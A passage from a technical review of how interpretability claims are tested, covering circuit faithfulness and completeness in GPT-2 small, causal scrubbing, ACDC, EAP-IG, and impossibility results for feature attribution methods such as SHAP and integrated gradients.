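Researchers test whether a circuit carries out a behaviour by ablating everything outside the circuit, or the circuit itself, and measuring the change in output. DeYoung and colleagues tested selected words in ERASER in much the same way. Researchers developed many of these circuit tests on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, often using a single kind of sentence.

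### Twenty-six heads that find a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and three colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied how the model completes unfinished sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off at "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object.

They measured success by the *logit difference*, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next word before converting scores to probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

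The researchers worked backwards from the output, replacing the signal from one attention head at a time with its value on a sentence with different names. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, which seemed to follow a simple procedure:

- *Duplicate token heads*, helped by induction heads, detect that "John" has appeared before.
- *S-inhibition heads* carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn later heads away from "John", the subject.
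- *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two *negative name mover heads* instead make "Mary" less likely, perhaps so that the model isn't too confident when it is wrong. Deciding which heads belong to the circuit is partly a matter of judgement. The researchers admit that they used an arbitrary cutoff to choose one group of eight heads, and a workshop version of *Interpretability in the Wild* counts 28 heads in total.

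To remove a head, they replaced its activation with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This average keeps the grammar but not the information about which name occurred twice. Setting activations to zero had given noisy results, possibly because later parts of the network rely on the usual average. They left the *MLP layers*, the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers, running throughout.

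### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then set three tests for their circuit. In the table, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F(X)$ is the average logit difference when everything outside $X$ is ablated. $K$ is a set of heads to remove, so $M \setminus K$ is the model without those heads.

| Criterion | What it asks | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
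| Faithfulness | Does the circuit alone perform like the model? | $\lvert F(M) - F(C)\rvert$ | 0.46 |
| Completeness | Do the two still match after losing the same heads? | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\rvert$ for every $K$ in $C$ | Up to 3.09 |
| Minimality | Does head $v$ matter, at least once some other heads have gone? | $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\rvert$ for some $K$ | At least 1% of 3.56 for every head |

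The circuit alone scored 3.10, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. The result seems less impressive in terms of probability, because the circuit makes the right name about 22 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with about 35 times for the full model.

Faithfulness is the counterpart of ERASER's sufficiency because both keep only the selected parts. Completeness covers both of ERASER's scores. It reduces to faithfulness if $K$ is empty, and if $K$ is the whole circuit, it compares the model without the circuit to a model with every head ablated, which is what comprehensiveness does for words. Some later papers make only this comparison. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls it completeness, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls a similar test necessity.

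Completeness matters because a network may compute the same thing twice. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but removing it changes nothing because the other remains, as in the $\max(x_1, x_2)$ problem.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers tried random subsets and whole classes of heads. The circuit did well on both. They then searched for the most damaging subset, adding one head at a time, and found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test, as the paper acknowledges.

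Faithfulness alone would have favored a simpler, less complete circuit. That circuit left out the negative name movers and the backup heads described below, yet its gap to the full model was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the fuller circuit. Removing random subsets or classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, although the targeted search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

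### Heads that take over

The researchers discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name mover heads at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally did little or nothing for the task, had begun to copy "Mary" instead.

Researchers now call this *self-repair*. It makes ablation harder to interpret than deleting pixels. Covering half of a goldfish picture leaves the other half unchanged, but ablating a name mover head changes the inputs to later heads, which may then behave differently. Because the test can change which components produce the output, a small drop in the output doesn't show that the ablated heads weren't contributing to it.

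Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Hase and colleagues had trained models to cope with missing words so that deleting words would give more meaningful scores. But if the guess about dropout is right, training a network to cope with missing components may make it harder to study by deletion, because the remaining components compensate for the deleted ones.

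One of their checks used no ablation. If the circuit finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, a second mention of Mary, the correct answer, should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that somebody could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The result is still good evidence for the role of duplicate detection, because it comes from the intact model and doesn't depend on any replacement value.

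### Testing what each part computes

A faithful circuit shows where a computation happens, but the labels on its heads could still be wrong. In 2022 Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a way to test the labels too. The method starts from a precise hypothesis about what each component represents, then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is correct.

Suppose a model takes three numbers and decides whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two answers, and C doesn't matter. On the input $(5, 6, 7)$, the researcher can replace A's activation with its activation on $(8, 0, 4)$, because both inputs start with a number above 3. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm applies this rule from the output back to the input, drawing new examples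 as it goes and making all the swaps at once. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

The score is the share of performance that survives:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the examples.

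Redwood Research swapped in activations from other inputs because researchers who say a component doesn't matter usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model would work without it. A zero or an average may be a value the component never produces, so the rest of the network may fail for that reason alone. The same out-of-distribution objection applies to covering parts of a photograph with grey.

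Swapping solves only part of the problem, because each activation is realistic but the combination may not be. One of the team's tests mixed activations from as many as 51 inputs. The team warns in its post that breaking the correlations between activations can make a hypothesis look better than it is.

In a small model that checks whether brackets balance, two partial explanations recovered 88% and 84% of performance, and a fuller one recovered 72%. For induction heads in a two-layer model, the usual account recovered only 35%. The team raised this to 86% by complicating the account, for example by letting a head match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

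A more specific explanation allows more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. The explanation "everything in the model matters" allows no swaps, so it gets a perfect score while explaining nothing. Explanations therefore can't be ranked by score alone, since a detailed one that scores 72% may be better than a vaguer one that scores 88%.

In the comments on the post, co-author Buck Shlegeris later wrote that his biggest regret about the research was thinking he knew how to interpret these numbers. He also wrote that the core contribution was a set of negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability within months. He suspected that few others used the method because it is tedious to program and makes explanations look bad. Another commenter partly disagreed, listing several uses on small models, including one where an explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic held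 up well.

OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers supports Shlegeris's view that causal scrubbing makes explanations look bad. Gao and colleagues found that even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They used mean ablation, checked that removing the circuit destroyed performance, and left full causal scrubbing as a future goal.

### Searching for circuits automatically

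Wang and colleagues found their 26-head circuit by hand, which would take far too long for most behaviours. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) turned the search into an algorithm, *ACDC*. Conmy had also worked on the 26-head circuit.

1. Start with the whole network, drawn as components and the connections between them.
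2. Beginning at the output, take one connection and replace what it carries with its value on a *corrupted* prompt, which resembles the original but calls for a different answer.
3. If the output hardly changes, remove the connection for good.
4. Continue back to the input.

To decide what "hardly" means, the researcher picks a threshold $\tau$ and removes the connection if

$$D(M \,\Vert\, H_{\text{new}}) - D(M \,\Vert\, H) < \tau$$

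where $H$ is the circuit so far, $H_{\text{new}}$ is the circuit without the connection, and $D$ is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities for the next word are from the model's.

One test of ACDC used sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

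ACDC has trouble with redundancy. For example, if a model computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with both inputs equal to 1 and a corrupted value of 0, ACDC removes whichever input it tests first, because the output stays at 1, and keeps the other, because removing both would reduce the output to 0. Conmy and colleagues report one case where the order changed their results. ACDC also tended to miss the negative name movers, because removing a component that harms performance looks like an improvement.

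They tested whether ACDC recovered the connections in circuits that earlier researchers had published. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of connections and about 0.5 for guessing. The docstring task is to complete the documentation of a Python function.

| Task | KL divergence, corrupted activations | The task's own metric, corrupted activations | KL divergence, zeros |
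|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Later year | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |

On the indirect-object task, ACDC performed well with corrupted activations but little better than guessing when activations were replaced with zeros. Switching the metric from KL divergence to logit difference hurt performance nearly as much. On two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, however, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros and did poorly with corrupted activations.

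Even the high scores show only that ACDC agrees with the circuits earlier researchers published. The published indirect-object circuit has 1,041 connections in this representation. Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably include unnecessary connections and miss important ones. Their score is therefore closer to ERASER's measure of agreement with people than to its tests of the model.

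### Gradients return

ACDC runs the model separately for each connection, so the computation required grows quickly with model size. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP), which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effect of every connection from two runs and one gradient computation. It applies attribution patching to connections instead of activations.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, noticed that EAP is "essentially identical" to a version of gradient times input, and that researchers working on input attribution had already studied and improved that method. They borrowed the improvement from Sundararajan and colleagues' integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, gives the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ the score

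$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the original and corrupted prompts as lists of numbers, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on each, $z_v$ is the input to $v$, and $L$ is the loss. Instead of taking one gradient at the original prompt, the method averages the gradients at $m$ blends of the two prompts.

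The flat function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, whose gradient at 2 is zero, shows the benefit. With $m = 5$, the number of steps Hanna and colleagues chose, the blends between 0 and 2 are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Their gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives 0.8, close to the correct answer of 1.

Plain EAP also can't use KL divergence, the measure Conmy and colleagues recommended. On the original prompt, the unaltered model matches itself exactly, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradients are zero too. The blended prompts avoid this problem.

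On six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits that were at least as faithful as those from EAP, and often more so. Circuits found by actual patching were still sometimes more faithful than both. Hanna and colleagues also found that a circuit could share most of its components with a hand-made one and still be much less faithful, so they concluded that measuring overlap can't replace testing faithfulness. This is a problem for the scores in the ACDC table, which measure overlap.

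### How the replacement sets the score

To compare tasks, researchers usually rescale faithfulness so that the full model scores 1 and the *empty circuit*, with everything ablated, scores 0:

$$\text{normalised faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is a measure such as the logit difference. The replacement value affects both the circuit and the empty circuit, as an invented example shows:

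| Replacement | Full model | Circuit | Empty circuit | Normalised faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 0 | $3/4 = 0.75$ |
| Zero | 4 | 1.5 | −1 | $2.5/5 = 0.5$ |

Both rows are for the same circuit in the same model. Someone who required a score above 0.7 would accept the circuit under mean ablation and reject it under zero ablation.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the same thing happens with real circuits, where small, reasonable-looking changes in how researchers ablate often change the faithfulness score significantly. Its case studies are the indirect-object circuit, the docstring circuit and a circuit for recalling facts about sports players. Months earlier, Hanna and colleagues had written that they expected mean ablation and patching to give similar results.

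Conventions still differ, sometimes in ways that make a score mean less than it seems to. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) presents its faithfulness score as a test of whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient, but the test ablates only neurons outside the circuit, so it can show only sufficiency. The score's zero point comes from ablating every attention head and neuron, but when the researchers score a circuit, they leave all the attention heads and the first 16 layers intact. A circuit with no neurons in it could therefore score well above zero.

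Measuring necessity separately makes a difference. In *Sparse Transformer*, circuits of 20 neurons gave the next word, on average, about 101% of the probability that the full model gave it. (A circuit can exceed 100% if the neurons outside it mostly suppress the answer.) Fourteen of the 16 circuits reached at least 95%, but ablating the circuit cut the probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. In some of the others, the model evidently had another way to reach the same word.

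*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) raises the more serious problem that the worse of two circuits can get the higher faithfulness score. The researchers edited reference circuits to create rivals of the same size, then compared the faithfulness ranking with how well each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on held-out data. Sometimes a rival scored higher than a circuit with a known mechanism but reproduced substantially less of the behaviour. This happened even when the replacement activations came from other prompts, as Redwood Research had recommended.

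That result matters more as programs begin to optimise the score. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to remove connections from GPT-2 small and rewards it for the faithfulness of what remains. The agent found faithful circuits for twelve behaviours and for one it hadn't seen in training. But if the score is sometimes higher for a worse circuit, an agent trained to raise it may learn to find such circuits. Hase and colleagues' search for high-scoring words had raised the same doubt.

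### Statistical tests and a shared benchmark

A score means little without a comparison, as the random words in ERASER showed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit scores better than all 100. This rules out very poor circuits, but the test is probably easy, since a random set of connections may not even link the input to the output.

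*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses more demanding statistical tests. They check that a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, that the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. The researchers applied the tests to six published circuits. The docstring circuit passed the test for having no unnecessary parts, but in two of the circuits the researchers could remove 20% of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

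These tests help researchers judge one circuit, but they don't make results comparable across papers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal work on interpretability, criticized most studies for inventing their own evaluations, which makes it hard to measure progress. Mueller, the survey's corresponding author, led the *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* in 2025. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) lists the benchmark among the resources that make faithfulness and the recovery of known circuits easier to test. A common benchmark lets researchers compare methods under the same rules, but how the methods rank may still depend on the replacement value.

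### Where the tests came from

The early papers on circuits seem to owe little to the studies of deleted pixels and words. Wang and colleagues cite none of the main ones: Samek and colleagues' pixel tests, RISE, ERASER and ROAR. They do cite *Attention is not Explanation* as a warning that explanations can mislead, and that paper was written by two of the researchers behind ERASER, which defined the earlier pair of scores.

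Conmy and colleagues came closer to engaging with earlier work on explainability. They cite a 2017 paper by Fong and Vedaldi that explains image classifiers by altering parts of the picture, but only to support the remark that people regard neural networks as black boxes. They also cite Jacovi and Goldberg on faithfulness, and Lipton in a footnote, but not ERASER or ROAR. In arguing against replacing activations with zeros or averages, the main post on causal scrubbing discusses other work on network internals but not the long debate over what to replace missing pixels with.

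Wang and colleagues describe the noise from zero ablation as something they found in practice, and the backup heads as a surprise. This is the kind of evidence needed to conclude that they rediscovered these problems, since missing citations alone don't prove that researchers didn't know the earlier work. Rediscovery probably set them back only a little, because they recognised the problem of redundancy quickly and designed a stricter test for it than ERASER had.

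Later researchers mostly took the scores from earlier work in their own field. *MechRL* credits its definition of faithfulness to Wang, Conmy, Hanna and their colleagues. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* cites Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). A newcomer who followed these references would encounter removal-based scoring as an idea from circuit research and could easily miss its earlier use in image and text classification.

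Gradient attribution came back into use, this time for measuring circuits. In EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues credited the earlier work and used its remedy, a clear case of adoption.

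## Proofs and experiments on conflicting explanations (2022–2026)

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

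Nearly all of them thought the raw scores couldn't be compared, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. Instead, they compared which features came top, in what order and with which sign. One recalled a refused loan where one explanation showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it weighing against refusal.

### Measuring the disagreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain why a model rates a defendant as high-risk, and a plus sign means that the feature raised the rating:

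| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prior offences (+) | Prior offences (+) |
| 2 | Age (−) | Time in jail (+) |
| 3 | Time in jail (+) | Age (−) |
| 4 | Sex (+) | Sex (−) |

The measures give six different answers for this invented example:

| Measure | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same rank | 0.5 |
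| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.75 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and the same sign | 0.25 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both methods put in the same order | 0.83 |

The researchers then compared six methods on tables, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the seven-feature COMPAS data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the first pair disagreed strongly with the second. On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP that uses LIME's regression) had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large regions. Integrated gradients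 and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

Some of the agreement on COMPAS would be expected by chance. The researchers compared the top five features out of only seven, and two random selections of five would share 71% of their features on average.

They also ran an online study with 25 people from universities and companies, who each saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of cases, participants thought the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked the pairs to show different levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how often methods conflict in general.

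When participants noticed a disagreement, they said which explanation, if either, they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. About another third were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

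Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements between explanations. This figure appears to come from the 14 participants who said they had met the problem at work. Half of them had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and 36% had no answer. The 86% therefore seems to be 12 people. That is enough to show that the problem exists, but not to estimate how common it is among data scientists.

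### Different neighbourhoods, different answers

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods all fit a linear model $g$ to the opaque model $f$ around the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ determines which changes are likely, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. The methods differ in where they compare the two models and in whether they match outputs or slopes.

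| Method | Where it compares the models | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Extremely close to the input | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | At random points around the input | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | At random points around the input | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | At the end of the line from zero to the input | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Along the whole line from zero to the input | Slopes |
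| Occlusion | With one feature deleted at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | With random sets of features deleted, favouring copies close to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | With random sets of features deleted, using Shapley weights | Outputs |

For the one-feature model $f(t) = 3t - 2t^2$, the slope is $3 - 4t$. At the input $t = 1$, the gradient method gives the slope at that point, which is −1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 1, the average slope between 0 and 1. Both numbers are correct, because the output rises from 0 to a peak of 1.125 at $t = 0.75$ and then falls to 1.

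Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose an explanation fits $f$ closely everywhere in one neighbourhood. There is always another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \max_{x}\; \ell(f, g, 0, x)$$

which is the smallest worst-case error that any model in the simple class $\mathcal{G}$ could achieve over all inputs. To prove it, they find an input where the explanation does badly and construct a neighbourhood that contains it.

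The theorem is less discouraging than its name suggests, because an explanation can still be accurate in the neighbourhood the user cares about. A straight line that fits a curve at one point will miss it somewhere else, but it can still fit well near that point. If $f$ is linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem rules out nothing. In practice, nobody can name the best explanation without first saying which changes to the input matter.

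Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method that can recover the opaque model exactly when that model is linear. They also point out that, as far as they know, LIME's software doesn't hold back any altered copies of the input to test its fit, so it can overfit when it has only a few copies.

### Attributions that can't tell rising from falling

A user might accept that an explanation fails far from the input and still expect it to work nearby. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can fail too for methods with two properties:

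- A method is *complete*, as integrated gradients are, if its attributions add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, where the baseline can now be an average over many inputs.
- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and their supporters often present such properties as a reason to trust them. The following two models, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, show the problem:

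| | $f(t) = t$ | $f(t) = 3t - 2t^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Output at 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at $f(1) - f(0) = 1$ for both models. If $t$ is an applicant's income and the output is a loan approval score, earning a little more raises the score under the first model and lowers it under the second. The applicant can't tell from an attribution of 1 which model the bank uses.

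An attribution of zero can mislead too. The model $f(t) = t^2 - t$ gives 0 at both 0 and 1, so the attribution is 0, but the model's slope at 1 is +1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's results. The values alone can't establish that conclusion, though Bilodeau and colleagues didn't show that it was false.

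The attribution can also change when the function near the input does not. If $f(t) = t$ still holds from 0.9 upwards but the output at $t = 0$ drops to −1, the attribution doubles to 2.

### The theorem and its proof

To generalise the example, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as running a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model behaves in a certain way within a distance $\delta$ of the input, for instance that its output rises with feature $j$. The alternative is that it behaves in some other way, for instance that its output falls as feature $j$ rises. The user sees only the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis with a probability that depends on it.

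*Specificity* is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and *sensitivity* is the probability of correctly rejecting it. Each is the guaranteed value, calculated for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method, and any rule the user might apply to its attributions,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always rejecting gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule based on these attributions can guarantee a better trade-off.

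The proof constructs two models that differ in exactly the way the user wants to detect:

1. Fix the two behaviours near the input, one rising and one falling.
2. Extend each with straight lines outside that neighbourhood. Linearity lets us treat feature $j$ on its own, and completeness then makes its attribution equal to its function's value at the input minus the average value over the baseline.
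3. Adjust the slopes of the outer lines. This changes the average over the baseline, and therefore the attribution, without touching the behaviour near the input. Choose slopes that give both models an attribution of 0.
4. The user sees 0 in both cases and rejects with the same probability $p$. Sensitivity is therefore at most $p$ and specificity at most $1 - p$.

The theorem shows that, for any two local behaviours a user wants to tell apart, there is one model with each behaviour such that both models have the same attribution. This is stronger than showing that some pair of models shares an attribution, which is expected because any short summary of a model will be the same for some pairs of models.

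### How far the theorem reaches

The proof needs a class of models rich enough to contain the two constructions. Neural networks with ReLU qualify, but someone who knows that the model is linear can read its behaviour from the attribution. The baseline must also include values outside the neighbourhood, and the features must be able to take many values. For SHAP, the proof covers the common version, which fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the original version but haven't proved it.

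The more serious limit is that the guarantee concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce the awkward models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore considered random models of the form $f(t) = at^n - t$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve. If the baseline averages zero and has a wide enough spread, the attribution and the slope at $t = 1$ have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time.

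They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs per network, they moved single features up and down by as much as 10% of their range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the attributions had predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method performed close to chance on images.

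The image results are harder to interpret because the researchers tested individual pixels. Few people read a saliency map to learn about one pixel, so a method that fails this test might still identify a useful region. The tabular results are closer to real use, since an applicant may well ask about income alone.

The theorem doesn't rule out every use of integrated gradients either. Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG uses them to estimate the effect of patching in an activation from a corrupted prompt. That effect is a difference between the input and the baseline, which integrated gradients compute exactly for a single feature. The same number is unreliable as a prediction about small changes.

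Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to decide what question needs an answer and then put it to the model directly. If a hospital wants to know whether a watermark affects a diagnosis, it can alter the watermark and run the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in a feature. By their formula, $n$ random queries within a distance $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

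$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never report an effect that isn't there. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries give a probability of $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features that change together, and ten pixels take roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%. Karvonen and colleagues' edits to prompts are the same kind of direct test, although a prompt allows far too many edits to try them all.

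### What an explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the plain gradient can detect whether a feature matters if the change in the feature is small enough. How small it must be depends on the model, so someone who knows nothing else about the model can't tell whether a given change is small enough. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examined this problem by asking how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be.

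They start with all the functions the model might be, given what the user already knows, and keep those with the right output at the input being explained. They then keep only the functions that would also receive the same explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if this second step leaves a less complex set, as measured by *Rademacher complexity*, which is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

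A gradient isn't informative in this sense if the user knows only that the model is differentiable. A slope of −1 at $t = 1$ rules out every function with a different slope there, but the remaining functions can still behave in almost any way a tiny distance away. SHAP isn't informative about decision trees of unlimited depth either.

Explanations can become informative when the user also knows limits on how the model behaves. Suppose the user of $f(t) = 3t - 2t^2$ knows that the output at $t = 1$ is 1, that the slope there is −1, and that the slope never changes by more than 4 per unit. If the slope stayed at −1, the output at 1.1 would be 0.9. The limit on how fast the slope changes means that this estimate is wrong by at most 0.02, so the output must be between 0.88 and 0.92. It is 0.88. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients become informative when the model's slopes and curvature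 are small, and that SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees. A developer could also guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region instead of at a single point.

They go too far when they conclude that, for complex models, such explanations provide no "tangible information whatsoever". By their definitions, an explanation can rule out many functions and still be uninformative because the remaining set is just as complex as before. A gradient still accurately describes the model's local behavior at one point. Their result supports a narrower version of Rudin's complaint, since the explanation is least useful when the user knows least about the model.

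### Rankings that change after retraining

The results described so far concern one model at a time, but *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) compares models that differ only in their random training seed. In its example, a lender's data include annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. A model can rely on either, so income may rank first after one training run and the debt ratio after the next.

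They ask for a ranking of features that is faithful to each model, stable (the same for every model) and complete (without ties). This use of "complete" is unrelated to Bilodeau and colleagues'. The short proof is that if one model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt ratio, a single ranking that puts either feature first is unfaithful to one of the models.

This argument is valid, but it follows almost immediately from the definitions. If two models rely on different features, they should get different explanations. An auditor examining a bank's deployed model doesn't need the result to hold for models the bank never deployed. Caraker and colleagues nevertheless claim that SHAP-based audits for discrimination are "provably unreliable" when features are correlated.

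Their solution, *DASH*, averages SHAP values over many retrained models and reports ties between interchangeable features. As they acknowledge, this describes what models of a given kind tend to learn. Someone refused a loan, however, wants to know about the particular model used in that decision.

The preprint warrants caution for other reasons too. Its three authors describe themselves as independent researchers, and its title page names no journal or conference, so it is best treated as unreviewed. It also wrongly credits Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, when SHAP has both properties.

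Caraker and colleagues used the proof-checking program Lean to verify 305 theorems and lemmas. Lean can confirm that conclusions follow from their assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real models. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, their idealised formula for gradient-boosted trees predicts that one will get 5.26 times as much credit as the other. This should match the ratio of how often the trees used each feature, but the measured ratio was 1.30 for trees of depth 3 and 1.90 for trees of depth 6. Caraker and colleagues call such formulas order-of-magnitude predictions. Their survey, which found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, would be more useful than the theorem if other researchers could reproduce it.

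### Thousands of explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these conflicts remain when researchers can observe a network's computation directly, by checking whether the usual standards for circuits lead to a single explanation. The paper borrowed the term *identifiability* from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine a single set of parameter values.

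The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. "A or B, but not both" needs an OR and an AND, while "A without B, or B without A" uses different intermediate steps. The network was small enough that they could try every possible circuit.

First they searched for circuits that gave the right answer on their own, with the rest of the network removed. They found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. This is ambiguous even for one neuron, as a made-up example shows:

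| Inputs | Activation | Read with a cutoff of 0.3 | Read with a cutoff of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with the lower cutoff and AND with the higher one. Each later neuron's interpretation has to be consistent with those of the earlier neurons, but the circuits still had about 536 valid interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total.

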